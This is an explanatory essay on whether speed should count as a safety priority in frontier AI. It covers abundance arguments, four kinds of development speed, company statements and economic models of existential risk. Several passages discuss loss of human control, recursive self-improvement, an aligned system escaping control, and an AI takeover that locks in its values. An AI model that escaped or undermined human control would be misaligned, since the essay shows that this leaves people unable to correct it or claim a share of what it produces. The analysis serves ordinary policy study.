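# Abundance and Caution in Frontier AI: Whether Speed Should Count as a Safety Priority

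## What abundance and speed mean in AI development

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often justify fast development by the abundance they expect it to bring, including new medicines, cheaper goods and energy, and faster science. Some people also treat abundance as a safety goal, because they think delay leads to deaths or prolongs other dangers. Others fear that humans could lose control of these systems. Some of them want development to slow down, while others want it paused for many years or banned by law. People on every side use "abundance" and "speed" in several senses, which causes much of the disagreement.

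### Two meanings of abundance

AI companies use "abundance" to mean a large and lasting fall in the cost of goods, health care, energy and knowledge, caused by advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, moved from biology into AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists medicine, science, poverty reduction and quality of life as the areas that stand to gain. In the same essay, Amodei pledges himself to a future of abundance, empowerment and medical and scientific wonders, and the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* includes this pledge in translation.

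An American policy movement is also called abundance but makes a different argument. In its best-known text, the 2025 book *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that well-meant rules in many liberal cities have severely restricted the supply of housing and infrastructure. Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, summarises the method as settling the goal first, then working backwards and keeping procedure in line with it. California's high-speed railway is the standard example of what goes wrong. The state planned to finish it by 2020, and the cost has since risen from $33 billion to $128 billion, partly because of long environmental reviews. The usual example of success is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme of May 2020 that changed testing requirements and incentives for drug companies and had the first COVID-19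 vaccines ready seven months later.

Builders already know how to build houses and railways, so Klein and Thompson see the main obstacles to abundance as legal and political. AI companies, by contrast, expect abundance to come from systems that do not exist yet. A person can accept either view without the other. For example, someone could consistently want faster permits for housing and power lines but slower development of frontier AI.

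Frazier applies the movement's method to AI and identifies shortages of computing power, data, trained people and electricity. He wants public computing infrastructure, public data banks, broader training programmes and special zones with quick permits for the power plants that feed data centres. More electricity would help the largest developers too. But his main complaint is that commercial chatbots multiply while tools for schools and public health lag behind. That complaint is about who gets to use AI, and little of it depends on the leading companies training their next model sooner.

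### Four speeds

"AI is moving too fast" and "we must not slow AI down" can each refer to at least four different rates.

One is the growth of frontier capability. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier laboratory is a company that trains such models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into an index of capability. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

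Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. METR, an independent safety research organisation, spent eleven weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that much of the benefit came from three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Employees who worked with the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is better evidence of heavy use than of a twelvefold gain.

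Public release is the part of AI development that most people notice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. A release can also be partial. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved.

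Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology into firms, clinics, schools and households. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, says that shopping through AI agents, which search and buy on a person's behalf, grew 80-fold in three months. It started from so small a base that the growth has not yet noticeably affected the wider economy. High capability does not guarantee diffusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Price also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

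A policy can slow one of these rates without slowing the others, as Anthropic's measures in late 2026 show. The company delayed frontier capability by moving the pretraining of its next frontier model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that November, so public release continued as before. Anthropic also plans to test a 14-day wait between the end of a frontier model's training and the model's first use in research on later models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The wait restricts one kind of internal deployment and would hardly affect customers.

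OpenAI's vetting of buyers for GPT-6 Cyber restricts the model's release but does not by itself limit OpenAI's own use of it. Other rules mainly affect diffusion. For example, Frazier mentions that California and Utah differ on what a company must disclose to consumers who talk to a chatbot. Such laws raise the cost of offering a service in each state but do not stop anyone from training a larger model.

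The four rates affect one another. The strongest link is from internal deployment to frontier capability, since METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the help that AI gives its researchers. A long enough wait before internal use would therefore delay later models too. Limiting only public release might have much less effect. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. If the companies withheld those models but kept training, the public would see a slowdown while frontier capability kept advancing, and outsiders could easily miss the advance. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace of progress has barely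 changed, but that this argument fails once unreleased models are included.

### The vocabulary of risk

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, propose limits on how far such a system may exceed people. They would measure this partly by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A perplexity score would help to enforce such a law only indirectly, because it doesn't measure whether people can control a model.

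The catastrophe probability is the chance that advanced AI kills most people or permanently disempowers humanity. There is no past record from which to calculate it, so every published figure is somebody's judgement. Amodei objects to the picture of a dice roll with fixed odds. In his view the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a bare number means little until someone attaches a course of action to it. For the choice of pace, the quantity that matters is a difference,

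P(catastrophe | fast development) − P(catastrophe | slow development),

where the bar means "given". Two people can agree that the danger is large and still disagree about whether this difference is positive, negative or close to zero.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then speed up further research. Progress accelerates only if the gain from each round outweighs the growing difficulty of the remaining problems and limits such as the supply of computing power. The Indian Express reserves the term for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human intervention, while The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* allows a little human involvement. RSI has not yet happened by the stricter definition. METR found that human researchers were still in charge at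 Anthropic and that AI largely served as a research assistant, though it also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon count for more.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model crosses one. Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which no model it had released to outsiders had reached before. OpenAI increased its monitoring and released the model. Crossing a threshold therefore does not necessarily stop a release, and it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk,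 but found it plausible that they had already passed its early-warning threshold.

### Three readings of "abundance is a safety priority"

Someone who calls abundance a safety priority may be making any of three claims. Each claim needs different evidence, so each has its own letter and name here.

Reading (a), abundance as protection, holds that becoming richer and more capable helps a society control dangers, because it can pay for research, inspection and repair and has better tools for all three. Amodei comes close to this when he writes that AI systems, pointed in the right direction, are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Altman and Brockman likewise say that AI already strengthens defence against cyberattacks. All three ask for limits, and none concludes that faster development is therefore safer. That conclusion also depends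 on defenders gaining more from each advance than attackers do, or gaining it sooner.

Computer security shows how uncertain that premise is. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. A defender can repair such flaws and a thief can exploit them, and OpenAI's decision to restrict access to the model is part of what favours the defender. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

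Reading (b) treats delay as a harm because people die or stay poor without something AI could provide. If an advance would save N lives a year, delaying it by T years leads to roughly N × T deaths, and on this view a policy that lets those people die is unsafe whatever its purpose. Frazier illustrates this with a fictional scenario. A blockade of Taiwan and a cyberattack on a maker of chip-making machines cut the supply of chips from 2028 to 2031, and slow approval procedures delay the recovery. A university storm-forecasting project shuts down because it lacks computing power, and the hurricanes of 2030 kill people who might have evacuated if forecasts had been better.

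The story is fiction and contains no estimate of N. It also complicates the argument for a faster frontier. In the story, universities and start-ups have to halt, while the big laboratories can keep working with the computing power they already have. The deaths result from blocked access to a specialised tool.

Reading (c) treats abundance as a separate good rather than as part of safety, so a society has to weigh benefits such as cures and cheap energy against the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's essay fits this reading best. Altman and Brockman list scientific discovery and treatments for disease as reasons to keep building, but say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced, Altman said that he loves technological acceleration but loves people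 more.

"Safety" means a low probability of catastrophe in the claim that abundance protects people, but it covers deaths from any cause in the claim that delay harms them. An argument can look stronger than it is when someone starts with cancer deaths and concludes that fast development makes a catastrophe less likely.

The three claims also have different weaknesses. Proof that new models help attackers more than defenders would badly damage the claim that abundance offers protection, but it wouldn't make a cure less valuable. If clinical trials delay cures far more than the limits of present models do, the claim that delay causes harm would lose most of its weight as an argument against slowing frontier development, though it would still count against slow trials. The claim that abundance is a separate good leaves open how much risk a given benefit is worth, and no experiment can settle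 that.

### The position in December 2026

A few American companies build the frontier models. According to Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-2026, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models are seven months behind on average. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, in an order that depends on the test. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 stood first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of commercially valuable work. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (*'Beyond our control'*, The Business Times). Capability is growing faster than before. METR estimates that test scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), although its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration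 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Several company heads now say they favour a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed one on 12 September. Amodei and Altman renewed the call on 30 November. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia also disagreed with a slowdown, and Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Eleven weeks after the September declarations, the United States had no new law requiring any company to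 slow down.

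## How AI companies argue from abundance to speed

Altman promised that AI would end most scarcity, and called for a vast building programme to achieve this, long before he asked for limits on superintelligence. Investors made the same case more bluntly. Altman and the investors make similar promises but treat safety very differently, and OpenAI's treatment of it varies between documents.

### OpenAI up to the summer of 2026

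In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from early 2023, OpenAI wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, could increase abundance, speed up the world economy and help discover new science. It also warned of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. It concluded that the benefits were too great for society to stop development for ever, but this doesn't settle how fast development should go.

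In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman quantifies the promise of abundance with three claims about the economics of AI. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. As intelligence rises in equal steps, its social and economic value grows faster than exponentially.

Because intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources required, which alone would be a reason to stop investing at some point. With R for resources and I for intelligence, the relationship is I = k ln R. If value V rose only exponentially with intelligence, as V = e^(aI), it would equal R^(ak), and whether ever larger investments paid off would depend on whether ak was greater than 1. Value that grows faster than any exponential eventually exceeds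 every power of R, so Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. His conclusion therefore depends on the claim about value, the one claim for which he offers no evidence.

He does support the claim about price with an example. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than the claimed tenfold fall each year, which would have lowered the price only 20- to 30-fold over those months.

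Altman predicts that by 2035 anyone should be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. He expects many goods to become much cheaper, though land and luxury goods may become more expensive. He treats safety and individual empowerment as a trade-off. He expects some unpopular safety limits but wants to lean towards empowerment as AGI approaches, because he sees the likely alternative as authoritarian governments using AI to control their people.

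*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) describes the mechanism more clearly. AI speeds up AI research, its earnings pay for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots and chip factories. Once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for a thousand such queries would cost about three cents. He expected systems with novel insights in 2026, useful robots perhaps in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s.

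In this essay, Altman tentatively suggests that developers should solve the alignment problem before they concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He defines the problem as guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want in the long run. Taken literally, this order gives no reason to hurry towards cheap superintelligence while alignment remains unsolved.

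Altman's *Abundant Intelligence*, published three months later, drops that order and doesn't mention safety. It says that ten gigawatts of computing power might find a cure for cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. Nobody wants to choose between the two, Altman writes, "so let's go build". He proposes a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and admits that reaching that rate will take years. At that rate, a second ten gigawatts would take only ten more weeks, so the choice would only be about which project went first. The weblog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *Sam Altman* (2025), posted the passage on 23 September and asked whether he was a visionary, a hype machine or both.

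OpenAI's 2026 statements vary in the same way. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises caution under uncertainty and expects that developers will at times have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. He also recalls that OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led the company to iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to learn from their use.

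In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out OpenAI's goals of building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. The company believes that AI may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI with electricity, which they credit with a good part of the 23-year gain in average lifespan by the end of the twentieth century. They also argue that researchers will need AI systems' help to make enough progress on alignment. On that view, faster AI research helps safety, but they still want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work falls behind.

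In *Building abundant intelligence* (31 July 2026), OpenAI's Sarah Friar describes abundance as both part of the company's mission and "the economic engine that drives our business". She argues that better models attract more customers, whose payments fund the next models. Her evidence includes an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, announced the day before. The article covers pricing and investment but not safety.

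### Andreessen and the other industry leaders

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) summarised it a few days later as a vision of technology leading to growth, progress and abundance for all. Andreessen expects this to come from a market in which innovation spirals upwards without end. His main example is medicine. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he believes medicine is in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can save lives "if we let it".

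In the manifesto's best-known claim, Andreessen says that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing an AI that would have prevented deaths is "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also attacks the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should prove safe before people use it widely. In his account, the people who impose caution are responsible for the deaths that follow.

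Critics replied within days. Another article in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end, and doubted whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* called the manifesto's opponent a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general. That criticism is weaker now, because people do call for slower development of frontier AI, including the heads of companies that build it. But most of them don't object to AI in medicine, so Andreessen's charge applies to them only if slowing the largest general models also delays medical treatments.

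Other company heads have their own slogans. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and xAI, promises "sustainable abundance", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "radical abundance", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offers "personal superintelligence". These slogans describe a benefit but not how much risk it would justify. Hassabis has also proposed a joint international effort on frontier research, which is hard to reconcile with racing to be first.

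The start-up Mechanize goes further than any of them by aiming to fully automate the economy. Altman and Pachocki reject that aim, writing that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should still decide what is worth doing.

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay written in a personal capacity, describes one way full automation could go wrong. Suppose a company's AI systems can do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than any competitor that still uses human labour. Human managers would then only slow the business down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to step aside, and competition would push other firms to do the same. Markets might eventually serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. The essay allows that humans could still benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard, but nothing in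 this process guarantees that, and most people could lose the power to claim a share of the output even as it became abundant.

### The argument step by step

Put together, these statements yield an argument in five steps:

1. AI lowers the cost of intelligence. This is a forecast, with several years of falling prices behind it.
2. Cheap intelligence, together with cheap energy, removes scarcity. This is a forecast with much less behind it.
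3. Scarcity kills. This is a fact about the present world, but how many of the deaths AI could prevent is a forecast.
4. Therefore delaying AI kills. This is a forecast about the effects of delay, and it becomes a value judgement once someone calls those effects murder.
5. Therefore developers should build fast. This is a value judgement.

Andreessen comes closest to asserting all five claims. OpenAI asserts the first two, accepts that AI will help treat diseases, and attaches conditions to the fifth.

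There is good evidence that a given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time, but the newest models can still be expensive. Some savings don't require a new model. OpenAI changed how the software around GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and managed context, and the model's score on a public set of ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the system produced only a sixth as much text. The same model also helped engineers cut the cost of serving customers by 20%, so progress in capability does lower prices, though it is only one of the causes.

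The claim that cheap intelligence will lead to the end of scarcity requires a much larger inference. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. Good governance is a large assumption. He concedes elsewhere that technology does not by itself increase equality, and that AI could easily upset the balance of power between capital and labour. His proposed remedies include a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

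Altman has also revised his view of how quickly the economy responds. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview he gave on 23 August, he expected in 2023 that GPT-4 would quickly transform the software industry. He now admits that he underestimated inertia, because companies buy slowly and people keep their habits. He still copies and pastes and keeps to-do lists by hand, although he has Codex, OpenAI's agent for such work. This inertia weakens the claim that delay kills, just as slow clinical trials would.

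The word "murder" adds a moral claim that no forecast can support. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and Andreessen's charge ignores that difference for anyone who slows AI down. But if a regulator is to blame for deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented, a developer is also to blame for deaths caused by an AI released too quickly. The charge by itself therefore favours neither speed nor caution. The choice between them depends on which leads to fewer deaths, and the manifesto's slogan assumes that speed does.

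AI's promised benefits justify building it fast only if speed does not add dangers large enough to cancel the lives it saves. OpenAI does not accept this unconditionally in its essay of 30 November. A person can therefore believe everything OpenAI promises about cures and cheap energy and still reject the conclusion that AI should be built fast.

The speakers also rely on different meanings of abundance as a safety priority. Andreessen argues that delay is itself a harm. OpenAI mostly presents abundance as a separate good to weigh against the risks, and the slogans of Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg fit this meaning best. OpenAI sometimes also argues that abundance protects people. Altman wants to use strong models quickly to secure open-source software, and he and Pachocki say that alignment research needs AI's help. Friar's article doesn't depend on any of these claims, because customers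 can want cheaper AI without having any view about safety.

### What changed in September 2026

Altman's change of tone was gradual. His texts of April and June had already allowed for stopping or slowing. In the August interview, he warned that humans could lose control of AI and that trying to prevent this could concentrate power in a few hands. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took its headline from the second warning. He repeated both on 14 September, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

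The larger change was in what OpenAI did and proposed. That month it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. In October Altman described three possible futures to his staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported his remarks, and Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026) gives the details. One future, which Altman seemed to prefer, has an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. In another, which he called the "Demis" plan after Hassabis, the leading laboratories join in a shared organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. In the last, which he called "terrible", a single company pulls ahead through recursive self-improvement and shuts out its rivals.

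According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Pachocki proposed common limits on 22 November, asking developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements required before each new threshold. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman added that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough, whereas *The Gentle Singularity* had treated it as the last obstacle to cheap superintelligence.

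OpenAI did not scale back the promise. In the same essay, it calls it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI. The next day, Altman told a conference held by Amazon's cloud business that AI was bringing a "new renaissance". Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027 and OpenAI's next class of models to be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

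Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, read the proposed limits as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because the limits can rise with confidence in safety and with human capabilities, and Altman himself calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter. But the September pause stopped real work for a time, so Downes's reading fits the proposal better than the company's conduct that autumn.

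The other leading laboratories also shifted, but Huang remained opposed through November, when he resigned as head of Nvidia over personal revelations and returned less than two weeks later. Andreessen's manifesto dates from 2023 and is not evidence of a change in either direction.

### The objection from commercial interest

The people who argue from abundance to speed often stand to profit from speed. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman calls more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue" and promises news about financing. In *Our principles*, he says OpenAI bought huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small because it believes in universal prosperity. Companies also present this reasoning to governments. In a policy paper on American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) combined Altman's promise of an "Intelligence Age" with a warning that China had 33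 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none.

Investors and suppliers have similar interests. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and he had political access when he wrote against any pause. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and that he was due at Schumer's AI forum the following week. Nvidia has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups that buy its chips. Critics on Wall Street call this circular financing because Nvidia is helping to pay for its own sales. Huang says the company is financing genuine demand. He owns about 3.6% of Nvidia, whose shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned to the company, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026).

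Suspicion of this kind dates back to the ChatGPT boom. A commenter on an Alignment Forum copy of OpenAI's 2023 essay, *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, accused the company of worsening the race between laboratories by releasing ChatGPT. Because of the profit incentive, the commenter strongly doubted that OpenAI had released it for good reasons.

The usual reply, which is correct, is that a motive does not refute an argument. A vaccine can work even though its maker profits from it. If cheap AI would prevent many deaths, those deaths matter however much money OpenAI makes. Advocates of caution can have financial interests too. *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic, whose head is the most prominent advocate of slower frontier development, filed in late October to sell shares to the public. A reputation for caution could attract customers and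 investors, and common rules could burden smaller competitors. Disqualifying everyone with a financial stake would exclude nearly every laboratory head from the debate.

Andreessen offers a further defence in a passage reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the economic value it creates, which would mean that nearly all the benefit goes to other people. But 2% of a trillion dollars is still $20 billion, which is a large incentive. The figure also covers only benefits. A developer who captures a small share of the gains may bear an equally small share of the damage when something goes wrong, and would then have too little reason to be careful.

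A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can check a published price, so OpenAI's interest in selling tokens is no reason to doubt the 80% cut. Altman's stake is a good reason to want independent evidence for his forecasts, because people outside the company can't check in the same way whether ten gigawatts might cure cancer or how soon an automated researcher will arrive. His admission that he overestimated the speed of adoption deserves more weight than his promises, because it weakens the case for the data centres he wants to finance.

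The September pause seems to be evidence of the same kind, since OpenAI lost time to its rivals. The company now cites that lost time as a reason for standards that would also bind those rivals, so even the precaution that slowed it most serves partly as an argument in its own interest.

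## The case that faster development lowers total risk

The most careful argument that speed protects people is mathematical, so readers can check it without trusting anyone's motives. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They accept that progress may raise the danger in the short run. But they call the trade-off between speed and long-term survival "typically illusory", and conclude that people who care about survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Their analysis covers technology as a whole, including vaccines and nuclear weapons, so applying the result to AI requires further assumptions.

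### Less time in dangerous conditions

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In the simplest model, it depends only on the world's level of technology, A. The danger is then a state risk, which accumulates as long as the world stays in a given condition. Nuclear arsenals, for example, pose some risk every year even if no one invents anything new.

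Adding up the hazard rate h over all future time gives the cumulative hazard X, and the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). If technology advances at speed v, crossing a small distance dA takes dA/v years. The sum over time therefore becomes a sum over levels of technology:

X = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ [h(A) / v(A)] dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of levels reduces total risk, even when the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. People living through the acceleration would leave the dangerous levels sooner, though they might think speed had made them less safe because they would also see the hazard rate rise sooner.

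Suppose that the world must pass through ten levels of technology to reach safety, and that each level carries a hazard of 1% a year. At one level a year, reaching safety takes ten years, so the cumulative hazard X is 0.10 and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5%. At two levels a year, it takes five years, and the probability falls to 4.9%.

This argument holds only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because any constant hazard above zero eventually adds up to infinity. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but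 people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

This argument depends heavily on an infinite time horizon. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,000 years. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and a high peak in risk lies ahead. That could well be right for someone concerned mainly with the next few centuries. A pause also differs from stagnation, because people can keep working on safety while it lasts. In the mathematical model of AI development in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), safety knowledge keeps growing while capability stands still, so the hazard rate falls during the pause.

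### Why richer societies spend more on safety

So far nothing explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model supplies a reason. A planner decides what share x of potential consumption people enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for measures such as pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

h = c · A^α · x^β,

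where c is a constant. A positive α means that new technology always adds danger if nobody reacts. They also assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society could lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

While a society is poor, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once the society is rich, extra consumption adds little and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar inverted U that economists have proposed for pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's account of an earlier version, in which faster growth makes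 people rich sooner, so they turn to safety sooner and the area under the risk curve shrinks.

Long-term survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough, which requires a parameter γ to exceed 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set it at 1.5, in line with estimates from macroeconomics. Their simulation starts around 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1% a year in 2024 and begins to fall about 25 years later. The probability of survival from 2024 onwards is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that probability by roughly 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the leap removes only ten years of low annual risk.

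Critics doubt that actual societies behave like the planner. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a copy of the forum post in which Aschenbrenner shared a preliminary draft, argued that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people become. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version makes the risk depend directly on technology, which answers much of Thorstad's objection but not the one about conquest.

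A more basic problem for AI is that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restricts this kind of formula to an economy that humans still control. An AI system that had taken over might weigh the risk of extinction correctly, but it might underestimate the risk if its values became fixed before anyone discovered that growth was dangerous. The protective effect of wealth therefore doesn't justify dismissing the loss of human control, because the effect works only while people keep that control.

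### When the danger comes from the passage

Transition risk comes from the passage to a new technology, however long people wait before it. Suppose the hazard per year grows as the speed of development to the power z, with k(A) as the danger of the step at level A. Then

X = ∫ k(A) · v^z dt = ∫ k(A) · v^(z−1) dA.

Faster development makes each year more dangerous but reduces the number of dangerous years. At z = 1 the two effects cancel, as in Russian roulette, where six pulls of the trigger carry the same total risk whether they take a minute or an hour. The economist Charles Jones assumes z = 1 in his models of AI risk. Faster development lowers total risk if z is below 1 and raises it if z is above 1.

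The table shows the difference for the ten levels in the earlier example. It gives the probability of catastrophe during the whole crossing if the hazard is 1% a year at normal speed.

| Type of risk | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk (z = 0) | 18.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Transition risk, z = 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Transition risk, z = 2 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

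If z = 2, for example, doubling the speed raises the yearly hazard to 4%. Over five years, the cumulative hazard is 0.20, twice the original figure.

The real world contains both kinds of risk, and the newer version of the paper focuses on the balance between them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. In a passage from the full text, quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), they add that this rate can be finite when simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this to mean that danger calls for acceleration.

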